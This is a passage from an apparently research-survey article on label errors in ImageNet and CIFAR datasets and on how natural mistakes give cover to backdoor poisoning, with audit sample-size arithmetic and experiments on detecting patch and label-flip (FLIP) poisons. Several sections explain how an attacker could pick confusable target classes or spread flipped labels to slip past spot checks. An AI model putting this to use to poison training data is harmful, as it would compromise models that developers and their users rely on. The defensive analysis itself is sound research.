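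Careful annotation can't settle label disputes between classes that overlap. ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook", and for "sunglass" and "sunglasses". "Tiger cat" overlaps with "tabby", and some "tiger cat" images show actual tigers. Kisel and colleagues list 151 classes that overlap with another class, form part of one, or nearly always appear alongside one. Whether a notebook labeled "laptop" counts as an error depends on the annotation rules, and ReImageNet accepts either label.

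The last big difference is how many objects people record. One picture labeled "computer mouse" shows objects from at least 11 other classes. ReImageNet has the highest share of images with several labels, 33.3%, because its annotators at first tried to label everything visible, down to objects a few dozen pixels across. This affects the error rate less than one might expect, because the original label is one of the valid ones in 92% of these multi-label images.

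ReImageNet's 5.5% is therefore a better guide than the headline 12% to how much cover label errors provide for mislabeled poison samples, and even the 5.5% includes the snakes.

### ImageNet's training set

All these projects relabeled validation images. The training set holds more than a million images, so researchers have mostly checked it with models.

In the best-known check, Beyer and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation to get out-of-sample predictions from a model called BiT-L. The predictions matched the existing labels for about 90% of the images.

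A model's prediction can differ from a correct label, so the other 10% of the labels are not necessarily wrong. On the validation set, BiT-L's predictions differed from 12.5% of the original labels and 9.5% of the corrected ones, so bad labels probably explain only a minority of the differences. In pictures with several objects, the prediction and the label may refer to different objects and both be correct.

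A model's agreement with a label doesn't prove the label is correct either, because models learn a dataset's labeling patterns. Images labeled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that picked one of the valid labels at random would match the original label about 30% of the time, but two of the best models matched it 71% of the time. They had evidently learned which of several valid labels ImageNet tends to use, much as the RVL-CDIP classifiers learned that dataset's consistent mistakes. The true error rate could therefore be above or below 10%.

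Beyer and colleagues removed the suspect labels and retrained a standard classifier for 900 passes through the data. Its accuracy on the corrected validation labels rose from 81.6% to 83.3%, even though it trained on about a tenth fewer images.

Tsipras and colleagues argue that the training and validation sets should have the same systematic problems, since the same procedure produced both. But Kisel and colleagues found some differences. The validation images are up to three years newer, and the "canoe" class contains mostly canoes in the training set but only kayaks in the validation set. Because of these differences, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* makes no claims about the training set.

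Kisel and colleagues found that thousands of training images have a pixel-for-pixel copy elsewhere in the training set, mostly under a different class. A model's predictions also suggest that nearly a quarter of the training images labeled "tiger cat" show tigers.

If the 5.5% rate did hold for the training set, more than 55,000 training images would have one clear object and a wrong label, and a few hundred poison samples would hardly change that total.

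### Fresh labels for CIFAR-10

By contrast, the 2021 survey confirmed errors in only 0.54% of CIFAR-10's test labels, and *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* treats the original labels as nearly error-free. The labels are this accurate because of how the dataset was made. Its makers searched the web for each class name, then assigned each student one class and had them remove pictures that didn't belong. They paid the students a fixed hourly wage, which gave them no reason to rush, and then checked the results themselves.

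In most annotation projects, a developer already has the images and a worker chooses a class for each one. One example is CIFAR-10N, a set of new labels for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Three workers from a pool of 747 on Amazon Mechanical Turk labeled each image. They earned three cents for every ten images, with a two-minute limit and a bonus for those who did more. The researchers rejected only workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern, such as giving every image the same class.

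The error rate depends on how one combines the three answers:

| Rule for choosing the label | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of three workers (a random pick if all three differ) | 9.0% |
| The first worker's answer | 17.2% |
| A wrong answer, if any of the three workers gave one | 40.2% |

The 40.2% figure is the share of images that at least one of the three workers mislabeled. The set is an artificial stress test, because building it requires already knowing the correct labels. The first two rules match what developers do in practice.

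These figures treat the original CIFAR-10 labels as correct, which is nearly true. All three workers agreed with each other on 60.27% of the images, and all three matched the original label on 59.79%. For the remaining 0.48%, about 240 images, the three workers independently chose the same label, but it differed from the original. Some of those original labels are probably wrong.

More careful collection lowers the error rate. For CIFAR-10H, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues gathered 511,400 judgments of the 10,000 test images (*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, 2019). Participants had no time limit and earned two and a half times CIFAR-10N's basic rate per image. Every 20 images, they saw an obvious one as an attention check, and the researchers dropped the 14 people who got fewer than 75% of these right. A single randomly chosen person's label for an image is wrong about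 5% of the time.

*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* argues that CIFAR-10N is closer to real annotation work than CIFAR-10H, because Peterson and colleagues built CIFAR-10H to study honest uncertainty and screened out carelessness. This seems right for a developer who buys cheap labels in bulk. But both datasets may overstate the rate of label errors in ordinary photographs, because CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide. Peterson and colleagues chose them partly because people make few mistakes on sharp pictures of distinct things.

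Label quality also varied within the project. The researchers had divided the images at random into ten batches, so no batch should have been much harder than another, but individual workers' error rates were about 13% in the best batch and 23% to 28% in the worst. The researchers conjectured that more people had submitted bad labels maliciously in the worst batch. They could not say whether anyone had meant harm, even though the cluster of wrong labels was large enough to notice and the dataset was closely studied.

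At these rates, FLIP's 1,000 flipped labels would far outnumber the natural errors in CIFAR-10's original labels, but they would be fewer than the about 4,500 errors left by a majority vote of three crowd workers or the about 8,600 left by a single answer per image. The cover CIFAR-10 could give an attack therefore depends on who labeled it, and experiments on the original labels test an unusually clean case.

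### Which classes people confuse

Natural label errors mostly confuse classes that look alike, partly because of how people collect labels. The number of such errors alone is therefore not enough to hide mislabeled poison samples.

ImageNet's makers searched the web for each class name and asked crowd workers to select the pictures that contained the named object, without showing them the list of other classes. When Tsipras and colleagues repeated this step, annotators accepted some other label at least as often as the ImageNet label for nearly 40% of the images. The procedure catches most blatant errors, such as a truck labeled as a bird, but lets through confusions between similar classes, because a worker who hasn't seen the alternatives may well accept a sidewinder as a horned viper.

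The weasel family shows how bad those confusions can get. Kisel and colleagues hired an expert to relabel four of its classes in the validation set:

| Class | Labels that were correct |
|---|---|
| Mink | 68% |
| Weasel | 44% |
| Polecat | 32% |
| Black-footed ferret | 2% |

Only one of the 50 images labeled "black-footed ferret" showed that species, and 80% showed domestic ferrets, which have no class of their own. Most of the other label errors in the four classes were also between related animals, such as otters and badgers. An attacker who relabeled some polecats as weasels would be adding to existing errors of the same kind.

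The errors in the crowd labels for CIFAR also fall mostly between similar classes. In CIFAR-10N, people confused trucks and automobiles far more often than other pairs, at a rate of roughly 25% to 30%, and they mostly mistook animals for other animals. In CIFAR-100N, the version with 100 classes, workers mistook snakes and worms for each other about a fifth of the time. For most classes, the wrong labels came mainly from fewer than four other classes.

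CIFAR-10N also has a low, fairly even background of errors between unrelated classes, presumably from careless clicks, so a few trucks are probably labeled "bird". In CIFAR-100N, about 25% of all labels fall outside the right broad category, and another 15% are wrong but inside it. Errors that cross categories can still be between things that look alike, because the categories separate sharks (fish) from dolphins (aquatic mammals), for instance.

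Some labels seem to confuse unrelated things because the picture contains both. Many CIFAR-100 pictures originally labeled "flatfish" show a man holding up the fish, and workers tend to label them "man". Tsipras and colleagues sorted ImageNet's classes into 11 broad groups and found the same pattern: people's labels crossed from one group to another mainly where objects from both groups often appear in the same picture.

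The standard patch attack does not fit this pattern well. If the attacker draws a hundred images at random from the nine other CIFAR-10 classes and labels them all "bird", about 44 of them will be airplanes, automobiles, ships or trucks. Some of the airplanes might pass for honest mistakes, though the trucks would not. Trucks relabeled as automobiles would blend in much better. They would also blend in better than automobiles relabeled as trucks, because CIFAR-10N workers were more inclined to answer "automobile" than "truck".

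The attack puts all its poisons into one class, which makes that class too large. Honest workers also favor some classes, so an oversized class doesn't by itself show poisoning. In CIFAR-100N they used the label "man" at least 750 times, although only 500 of the images belong to that class, and used "streetcar" only about 200 times. An auditor who finds too many images labeled "bird" would have to check what the extra images show. The extra "man" labels are largely on images of boys, babies, girls and people holding fish, while the poisons would include trucks and ships.

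## What sampling arithmetic says about spot checks

Relabeling a whole training set is expensive, so developers usually check a random sample of the labels and estimate the error rate from it. The example throughout this section is the patch attack, with 100 poisons labeled "bird" in a dataset of 50,000 images in ten equal classes, a poison rate of 0.2%.

How well a spot check works depends on how many natural label errors are mixed in with the poisoned samples. The calculations use three error rates: 0.54% for CIFAR-10 and 5.83% for ImageNet, which Northcutt and colleagues confirmed, and roughly 12% from *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*.

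### A check of 500 labels

Each randomly drawn label has a 0.2% chance of being a poison. The chance that 500 of them include at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.002)^500 ≈ 63%

An auditor who wanted a 95% chance would have to check about 1,500 labels.

So a spot check will quite often find a poison, but usually only one or two, along with about 3 natural errors at the lowest background rate, 29 at the middle rate or 60 at the highest. A reviewer who finds a truck labeled "bird" among 60 other mistakes will probably correct it without looking for others, leaving the other 99 poisons in the dataset.

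Real checks are often smaller. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) reviewed papers that introduced text datasets and found that the median sample was 200 items. None of the papers gave a statistical reason for its sample size, and many picked a round number. A sample of 200 labels has a 33% chance of including at least one of the 100 poisons.

### Noticing a higher error rate

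An auditor could also check whether there are too many errors overall, without examining each one. Suppose the auditor knows that honest annotators get a share p₀ of labels wrong. The poisons raise that share to p₁ = p₀ + 0.002. The auditor wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has a formula for this. With those two requirements, the number of labels to check is

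n = [ (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

At a background of 0.54%, the two terms in the numerator are 0.1205 and 0.0721. Their sum divided by 0.002 is about 96.3, and squaring that gives roughly 9,300 labels. The last column below is for an auditor who checks all 50,000 labels and looks only at the total number of errors.

| Natural error rate | Labels to check | Chance that a full count reveals the rise |
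|---|---|---|
| 0.54% | 9,300 | nearly 100% |
| 5.83% | 86,000 | 60% |
| 12% | 164,000 | 39% |

Two of the sample sizes are larger than the dataset, which is possible because the formula assumes an endless supply of labels. In those two cases, even checking every label would not reach the required 80%. If annotators get 12% of labels wrong, 50,000 labels will contain about 6,000 natural errors, give or take about 73 by chance. To keep false alarms at 5%, the auditor can't set the alarm threshold below about 6,120 errors, but a poisoned dataset would have around 6,100.

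The auditor in this case has looked at every label and can correct all 100 poisons, but can't tell from the total number of errors that anything unusual happened.

If the auditor knew the exact number of natural errors in this dataset, a full count would show exactly 100 more, and a sample of about 32,000 labels at the middle rate, or 38,000 at the highest, would be enough to detect the excess. But the auditor could get that number only by checking every label before the attack.

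The number of labels an auditor must check is inversely proportional to the square of p₁ − p₀, so if an attacker needs only half as many poisoned samples, the auditor must check about four times as many labels.

### When the natural error rate is unknown

All of this assumes that the auditor knows the background rate, but auditors rarely do. Only 18% of the human-annotated datasets in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* came with an estimated error rate. The paper recommends checking at least 500 items, which gives a margin of error of about two percentage points when the true rate is near 5%. That margin is ten times the rise the poisons cause.

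The auditor could estimate the background from a second set of labels known to be free of poisons. The uncertainty in that estimate roughly doubles the sample needed from each set, to about 19,700 labels when the background is 0.54%.

Reviewers also judge labels differently. The makers of TACRED, a text dataset for classifying relations, inspected 300 examples and estimated an error rate of about 6.7%. Other researchers later inspected the whole dataset and found 23.9%. At that rate, a random sample of 300 should have contained about 72 errors, but the makers found about 20. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap, so the two groups probably applied different standards. An auditor who takes the background rate from someone else's review could easily be wrong by several percentage points, which would hide a rise of 0.2 points.

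### Buying labels below a fixed error rate

A buyer of labels may not need to know the natural error rate. In acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing, the buyer inspects a sample from each batch and rejects the batch if the sample contains more than a set number of defects. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* describes the two risks in such a plan. The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a good batch, and the consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a bad one.

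*On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to labels. Under its stricter settings, a batch with 1% errors should pass 99% of the time, and a batch with 3% errors should fail 90% of the time. The plan doesn't guarantee either result for batches in between. The 100 poisons raise the error rate of a batch with few natural errors from 0.54% to 0.74%, which the plan is still meant to accept.

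Some official rules have the same form. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), from China's State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration, requires assessors to check at least 4,000 training items of each type by hand and pass the data if at least 96% are acceptable. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications* (2024), a draft from the same two bodies, voids a batch of safety annotations if more than 5% break the rules. Both limits apply to harmful content and rule-breaking responses, not to wrong class labels.

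Suppose, though, that a buyer used the first rule for label errors, checking 4,000 labels and allowing up to 160 to be wrong. The dataset with a 0.54% background error rate and 100 poisons would produce about 30 errors and pass easily. Even with 1,500 poisons, or 3% of the dataset, the expected number of errors would be only about 142, and the dataset would pass roughly 95% of the time.

Under a fixed error limit, the attacker's room to add poisons is the gap between the limit and the natural error rate, so cleaner data gives the attacker more cover. At a natural error rate of 5.83%, the same sample would contain about 233 errors, and the buyer would reject the batch even if no one had poisoned it. NIST notes that a common next step is to inspect the whole rejected batch and replace every defective item, which would remove the poisons as ordinary mistakes. Buyers set such limits partly because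 they expect natural errors, so the errors still help the attacker indirectly.

The poisons rarely change whether a batch passes, even when its error rate is close to the limit. If the buyer checks 500 labels and allows 30 errors, a batch with a background error rate of 5.83% passes about 61% of the time. Adding the 100 poisons lowers that to 54%.

Under a stricter rule, natural errors instead make the poisons less likely to survive, provided that honest annotators redo the rejected work. For annotations that teach a model to do a task, the 2025 Chinese standard requires a manual check of a sample from every batch, and the provider must redo the whole batch if the sample contains anything inaccurate. With a sample of 500, the poisons alone would trigger a redo 63% of the time, and a natural error rate of 0.54% raises the chance to about 98%. Applying such a rule to a large dataset would be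 expensive, because the buyer would send back nearly every honest batch too.

### Poisons that share one label

The calculations so far count errors without separating them by class, which discards a lot of information. The 100 poisons are only 0.2% of the dataset but about 2% of the roughly 5,000 images labeled "bird".

If the auditor suspects that class, the same formula gives about 160 labels for detecting a rise of 2 percentage points over a background of 0.54%. An auditor who doesn't know the target class has to test all ten, and each test could give a false alarm. The simplest correction is to allow each test a 0.5% chance of a false alarm instead of 5%, which replaces 1.645 in the formula with 2.576. The auditor then needs about 260 labels from each class.

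| Natural error rate | Whole dataset, total errors only | One suspected class | All ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54% | 9,300 | 160 | 2,600 |
| 5.83% | 86,000 | 930 | 17,000 |
| 12% | 164,000 | 1,700 | 32,000 |

The smallest of these figures are somewhat too low because the formula uses a normal approximation, and Klie and colleagues warn that such approximations can do badly when the error rate is close to zero. NIST gives a correction that adds one divided by the rise, here 1/0.02 = 50, which increases 160 to 210. An exact binomial calculation gives 216 labels for one suspected class, with an alarm if four or more are wrong. For all ten classes it gives 356 labels each, or nearly 3,600 in total.

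That is still well under half of the 9,300 labels an auditor would have to check using the overall error rate. In a dataset as clean as CIFAR-10, an auditor who looks at each class separately can detect these poisons with a manageable amount of work. At the higher background error rates, the auditor would have to check about a third or nearly two thirds of the dataset, depending on the rate. Natural errors provide cover at those rates, but much less than the overall calculation suggests.

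The class-by-class test also requires a background error rate for each class. People mislabel trucks and automobiles far more often than most classes, so an excess of 2 points in one of those would be weak evidence of poisoning. An attacker who can choose the target would benefit from picking a class that annotators already mislabel often.

But the auditor can also look at what the mislabeled images show. If the attacker picked the images at random, about 44 of the 100 poisons show vehicles, so a sample of 350 "bird" labels would have a 95% chance of including at least one vehicle. One could be a careless click, but several would be hard to explain as confusion between similar things.

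Label-only attacks need more poisons, so a spot check can find them much faster if most of them carry the same label. Dey and Islam counted where FLIP, the attack by Jha and colleagues, put 1,500 wrong labels in CIFAR-10. Of these, 1,209 were "deer" when the attacker wanted the model to call trucks deer, and 1,499 were "cat" when the attacker wanted it to call dogs cats. In the first case, about a fifth of the images labeled "deer" would be poisons, so a random 20 of them would contain about four.

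However, Dey and Islam point out that nothing in the attack guarantees this. The flips ended up mostly in one class because FLIP's search for labels happened to choose it, and even in the first attack, 291 flips were to labels other than "deer". An attacker who knew about the class-by-class test might accept a weaker backdoor to spread the labels more widely.

### A hundred poisons in a review queue

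Many teams let an algorithm flag suspicious labels for people to review, instead of sampling at random. In the 2021 survey, confident learning flagged 5,440 labels in ImageNet's validation set, and workers confirmed 2,916 as errors. Suppose a training set produced the same review queue, plus 100 poison samples that the algorithm also flagged. Whether it would flag them is a separate question that requires an experiment.

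The 100 poisons would make up 1.8% of the 5,540 items in the queue. The share of flags that reviewers confirm would rise from 53.6% to 54.4%, which is probably too small a change to seem odd. Each reviewer sees one image at a time, and a large project may divide the queue among many people, so perhaps no reviewer would see more than a few of the poisons.

If the team reviews the whole queue, it removes all 100 anyway, as ordinary mistakes, and never learns of the attack.

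The poisons can survive if the team runs out of time or money before finishing the queue. The natural errors and false alarms lengthen the queue from 100 items, which a reviewer could finish in an afternoon, to 5,500. A team that reviewed a random half of it would leave about 50 poisons in the data, which might be enough for some attacks. Starting with the most suspicious labels would probably work better, since a truck labeled "bird" is more clearly wrong than most natural errors.

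Recognizing the attack would take little extra work. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the 5,440 flags average about five per given label. If the team counted the confirmed errors by given label, a class with a hundred extra errors would stand out. Someone would then have to look at those images together, which would make the shared patch easy to see.

### Why detection needs assumptions

The class-by-class test works because the auditor guesses that all the poisons share a label. An auditor who searches for a patch likewise assumes that the trigger is a patch. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that an auditor has to make some such guess, because a trigger is just another feature of the data.

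Besides pasting hats onto cats, they give examples of triggers that nobody planted. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet model answer "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 models more likely to answer "deer". These work as backdoors even though nobody tampered with the training data. A detector that assumed nothing about attacks would have no basis for flagging a planted patch but not the antlers.

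*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion through formal statistics, finding that under very general conditions, no detector can work against every backdoor without some information about the attacker. It also recommends giving the attacker the advantage in any analysis, because attackers can adapt to a published defense.

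Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defenses by what they assume, and each assumption suggests a way around the defense:

- Some defenses look for poisons that form a separate group in the model's internal representations. An attacker who knows this can design poisons that blend in.
- Others expect a trigger of a certain size or shape, which a hat need not have.
- Another defense assumes that training on the poisons doesn't improve accuracy on clean images. Clean-label poisons can break this rule, because they are correctly labeled examples.
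- Defenses with mathematical guarantees assume that the features a model needs appear in more examples than the attacker can alter. Real datasets contain many useful features that are rare.

Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. To define strength, they take a feature such as "has a red square" and let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with that feature when the training set contains k other examples with it. The output here measures how strongly the model favors the example's given label. The strength is the gain from one more example:

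s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

The assumption is that the trigger is stronger, by some fixed margin, than every other feature that appears in the same number of training examples. The comparison uses their strengths at a chosen fraction of that number.

There is a reasonable argument for this. Before the attack, the model does not give the attacker's label to images with the trigger, so g(0) is low. If the attack works, g is high once all the poisons are in the training set, so adding poisons must have raised g quickly somewhere in between. If some natural feature were even stronger, it would make a better backdoor than the trigger, and a defender would have no reason to prefer removing the trigger.

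The defender doesn't know what the trigger looks like, so can't compute its strength directly. Khaddaj and colleagues get around this with a second assumption, that the model's output on any example is roughly a sum of separate contributions from the training examples. They estimated these contributions by training 100,000 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10. Their algorithm then searches for a group of examples that strongly raise the model's outputs on one another, as images with the same patch and the same label would. In most of their tests, it removes the top-scoring 10% of the dataset.

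In principle, this approach doesn't depend on the number of natural label errors. Scattered mistakes share no feature, so they should do little to raise one another's outputs. But consistent natural errors, such as the "advertisement" labels on RVL-CDIP's pages for unavailable images, could look like an attack. The algorithm also removes the highest-scoring examples even if the dataset contains no poisons, so a removal is not evidence of an attack.

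The first assumption failed in one of the eight attacks that Khaddaj and colleagues tried. That attack poisoned 5% of the data, and each model trained on half of the dataset, so it saw about 1,250 poisons. This was enough for the model to learn the backdoor fully, so one more poison made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead fixed the problem, but a defender who didn't know which examples were poisons would have had trouble noticing it.

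All eight attacks used poison rates between 1.5% and 10%, or 750 to 5,000 images. The spot-check example has only 100 poisons, and the experiments don't establish that a trigger would still be the strongest feature at that number.

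## Experiments that rank suspicious labels to find poisons

Researchers test whether an audit would queue poisons for review by planting known poisons in CIFAR-10 and checking how high the audit ranks them. The ranking depends heavily on the data used to train the audit's own model.

### The 2019 inspection test

The view that inspection exposes dirty-label poisons rests largely on one short experiment. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 images that they knew to be clean. They poisoned 100 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and used the classifier to compute a loss for every label. A mislabeled image, such as a truck labeled "bird", should have a high loss. They then looked through the images with the highest losses and found about 20 poisons in the top 300.

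A random 300 images would contain fewer than one poison on average, so the ranking helped a lot. A reviewer who saw twenty patched images of trucks, frogs and horses, all labeled "bird", would probably recognize the attack and search for the rest.

But a reviewer who only corrected those 20 labels would leave about 80 poisons in the data. When Turner and colleagues reproduced the standard attack, about 75 poisons were enough to make it very effective. Whether the ranking helps stop the attack therefore depends on whether the reviewer notices the pattern.

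Natural label errors probably did little to hide the other 80 poisons, since the CIFAR-10 training set probably has only about 270 such errors. A classifier trained on 1,024 images misclassifies many correctly labeled images, so most of the other 280 images at the top of the list were probably false alarms. A better classifier would probably have found more poisons.

The test assumes that the auditor has some trusted images, but this may not matter much at such a low poison rate. A random sample of 1,024 images from the poisoned dataset would contain about two poisons, which is probably too few to teach a model the trigger.

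Abbasi and colleagues still describe dirty-label backdoors as "naturally amenable" to defenses that check whether labels fit their images. That seems fair for attacks that add a visible patch, but less so for attacks that change only labels.

### How many flipped labels a backdoor needs

In FLIP, the label-only attack by Jha and colleagues, the search for wrong labels starts from a saved state θₖ of the attacker's privately backdoored model. One training step on patched images leads from there to θₖ₊₁. One step on clean images with the candidate labels leads to φₖ₊₁. The search adjusts the labels to reduce

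‖θₖ₊₁ − φₖ₊₁‖² / ‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖²

The numerator measures how far apart the two steps end up. The denominator stops the large steps early in training from dominating the search.

Attack success depends heavily on which images the attacker chooses. The table shows success rates on CIFAR-10 for a small network, ResNet-32, with a faint wave pattern over the whole image as the trigger. The last column is for an attacker who picks images of the source class at random and gives them the target label.

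| Labels flipped | FLIP | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 12.4% | not reported |
| 300 | 54.9% | not reported |
| 500 | 87.2% | 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% | 16.2% |
| 1,500 | 99.8% | 23.0% |
| 5,000 | not reported | 94.9% |

The random attacker has to mislabel the entire source class to get a reliable backdoor. A FLIP attacker needs to flip at most a fifth as many labels, but an audit that removed most of those flipped labels would probably stop the attack, since 150 flips have little effect.

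FLIP's success also depends on how much of the dataset the attacker sees. With 1,500 flipped labels, the attack success rate was 21.8% when the attacker had access to 20% of the images, 74.1% with 40%, and 92.4% with 60%. These results suggest that a colluding group of crowd workers would need to see around half of the dataset. A single dishonest annotator on a large project would probably achieve much less.

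Jha and colleagues tested three existing defenses, which all look for unusual examples in the internal representations of a model trained on the poisoned data. With 1,000 labels flipped, two of the defenses left attack success at 96% and 98%. The third, SPECTRE, reduced it to 1.3%, and Jha and colleagues recommend it to developers.

### The same audit on different features

Dey and Islam asked why such defenses often perform poorly against FLIP. The cause could be the test a defense applies or the features it uses. Features are the numbers a network uses to represent an image just before it classifies the image, and similar images normally have similar features.

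They attacked CIFAR-10 with 1,500 flipped labels, or 3% of the training set, and kept the images, labels and tests fixed while they changed the features. In the four versions of the attack, the trigger makes a model label trucks as deer, dogs as cats, cars as trucks or cats as dogs. Without a defense, the attack succeeded between 94% and 99.7% of the time.

They used two main kinds of test:

- The neighbor check finds the 20 images with the most similar features and computes the share that carry a different label. A dog labeled "cat" should have mostly neighbors labeled "dog".
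- The prototype check averages the features of all the images that carry each label. It then measures how much closer an image is to another class's average than to that of its own label. In the version that Dey and Islam prefer, they drop the 20% of each class that lies furthest from the average and recompute it, because poisons are likely to be among them.

The features came from three main sources. The first was a ResNet-32 trained on the poisoned labels. The second was the same architecture trained on correct labels, which serves only as a control because a developer with correct labels would not need an audit. The third was DINOv2, a public image encoder trained on web images without labels, which Dey and Islam used without further training.

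The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is the average of the precision at each poison in the audit's list. Precision at a poison is the share of poisons among the labels from the most suspicious down to and including that one. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score about 0.03 here.

| Source of features | Neighbor check, trucks as deer | Neighbor check, dogs as cats | Prototype check, trucks as deer | Prototype check, dogs as cats |
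|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on poisoned labels | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Model trained on correct labels | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen DINOv2 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.73 |

Both tests do badly on the poisoned model's features and much better on the others. As the network learns to call the mislabeled dogs cats, its features for those dogs move toward its features for cats. By the end of training, the dogs' neighbors are cats, so the label "cat" looks right. The control rules out the possibility that this kind of network has poor features for finding label errors, because the same network does extremely well if it has never learned the wrong labels.

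Ranking by the poisoned model's own loss has a similar problem. To catch 90% of the poisons this way, Dey and Islam would have had to delete 14,382 correctly labeled images in the truck attack and 29,393 in the dog attack. With the prototype check on DINOv2 features, they would have had to delete only 69 and 2,082. These counts treat every label the attacker left alone as correct. The classifier in the 2019 test avoided this problem because it learned only from trusted images.

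Running the frozen encoder over the dataset took less than five minutes, about 8% of the time needed to train the model once. However, the encoder is unusually well suited to CIFAR-10. An image's nearest neighbors in DINOv2's features are enough to classify 96.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Dey and Islam did not test medical scans or satellite pictures, for which the encoder might not group similar images as well.

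### What remains after deletion and retraining

Dey and Islam deleted the suspicious images and retrained from scratch to test whether the ranking led to a safer model. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Attack | Defense | Images deleted | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks as deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Trucks as deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
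| Trucks as deer | Prototype check | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dogs as cats | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dogs as cats | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dogs as cats | Prototype check | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

A clean model also classifies about 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats, so attack success after the prototype check was about 18 percentage points above that baseline. Results were similar for cars labeled as trucks and cats labeled as dogs, with about 24% to 25% attack success remaining. Wrong labels between similar classes are harder to find, partly because some of them look plausible.

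SPECTRE stops the truck attack, as Jha and colleagues had reported, but it deletes a fifth of the dataset to do so. Its scores are comparable only within a class. In the dog attack, Dey and Islam first had it delete the 2,728 images with the highest scores across all classes, which caught 23% of the poisons. Nearly all the poisons were in the "cat" class, but 2,372 of the deleted images were from other classes. Deleting the same number of images from "cat" alone would have caught about 80% of the poisons, but a real auditor doesn't know which class to search and has to delete from all of them.

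Comparisons between defenses sometimes obscure this drawback. *SCR* (2026), which introduces a newer detector, gives SPECTRE both the target class and the number of poisons. When given the target class, SPECTRE was roughly competitive with the prototype check in the dog attack.

A developer who knows nothing about the attack could still apply the neighbor check by deleting every image for which more than half the neighbors carry a different label. In the truck attack, this rule caught 91.3% of the flips, leaving about 130, and attack success fell to 8.6%. In the dog attack, it caught 67.7%, leaving about 485, and attack success was still 53.6%. That cleanup removed 2,728 images, about 1,015 of them poisons, but it would look routine to the developer, who would have no sign that a backdoor had survived.

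### Why a high AUROC can mislead

Researchers often compare audits by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that an audit ranks a randomly chosen poison as more suspicious than a randomly chosen label that isn't a poison. A perfect audit scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

Dey and Islam also ran confident learning, the method behind the 2021 survey, on the DINOv2 features with cross-validated probabilities. In the dog attack, it reached an AUROC of 0.959, slightly above the prototype check's 0.951. But when, for each method, they deleted the 2,728 highest-ranked images and retrained, attack success was 67.3% with confident learning and 25.7% with the prototype check.

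Even with an AUROC of 0.959, an average of 4.1% of the 48,500 labels that the attacker did not touch rank above a given poison. That is about 2,000 labels, which is most of the deletion budget.

The average also says nothing about how the poisons are spread through the list. Take two invented audits of the same dataset, each with a budget of 2,728 deletions:

- Audit A ranks 1,200 poisons at the very top and the other 300 halfway down the list. Its AUROC is 0.90.
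- Audit B puts 3,000 correct labels at the top, followed by all 1,500 poisons. Its AUROC is 0.94.

Audit A removes 1,200 poisons and audit B removes none, although B has the better AUROC. AUROC gives equal weight to every part of the ranked list, but a developer acts only on the top.

AUPRC gives more weight to the top of the ranking, and here it favors the prototype check, with 0.73 against 0.35 for confident learning. But it isn't reliable either. In the truck attack, confident learning and the neighbor check had similar AUPRCs, 0.58 and 0.61, but confident learning left attack success at 51.3%, while the neighbor check left it at 8.6%, possibly because some flips matter more than others. Jha and colleagues got a much stronger attack from the flips their search scored highest than from random flips, so an audit that misses the strongest flips could leave a working backdoor even if it catches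 many of the rest.

Dey and Islam recommend judging an audit by how the retrained model behaves. Researchers can do that because they planted the backdoor themselves. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure attack success and has to rely on experiments that other people ran on other data.

### When cross-validation learns the trigger

FLIP leaves the training images untouched, so Dey and Islam's results don't show whether a cross-validated audit can find poisons that carry a trigger patch. The model that scores these poisons may have learned the trigger from the other folds, and its predictions would then match their labels.

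In the example with 100 patched images and four-part cross-validation, each model trains on about 75 poisons, which is about as many as the standard attack needed in Turner and colleagues' reproduction.

For each model, the held-out poisons are new images with the trigger, so the share it assigns to the attacker's class should be close to its attack success rate. If that rate is 95%, about 95 of the 100 wrong labels will match the predictions, and only about five will look suspicious. Most natural errors have no trigger to make the model predict the wrong label, so the audit could remove them and keep nearly all the poisons.

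Using more parts makes this worse, since ten-part cross-validation leaves about 90 poisons in each training set. An auditor could instead train each model on a small random subset. A subset of 2,500 images would contain about five poisons, probably too few to create a backdoor. However, the models would be less accurate and raise more false alarms, as in the 2019 test. This approach also stops working at higher poison rates, because at 5% the same subset would contain about 125 poisons.

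There seems to be no published experiment that directly measures how often cross-validation accepts patched poisons. The indirect evidence comes from images that the model did train on:

- Turner and colleagues followed the loss on 300 poisons during training. It was about as low as for clean images, and often much lower. Without the trigger, the loss on the same pictures stayed high, so the model was relying on the trigger. These were clean-label poisons, however.
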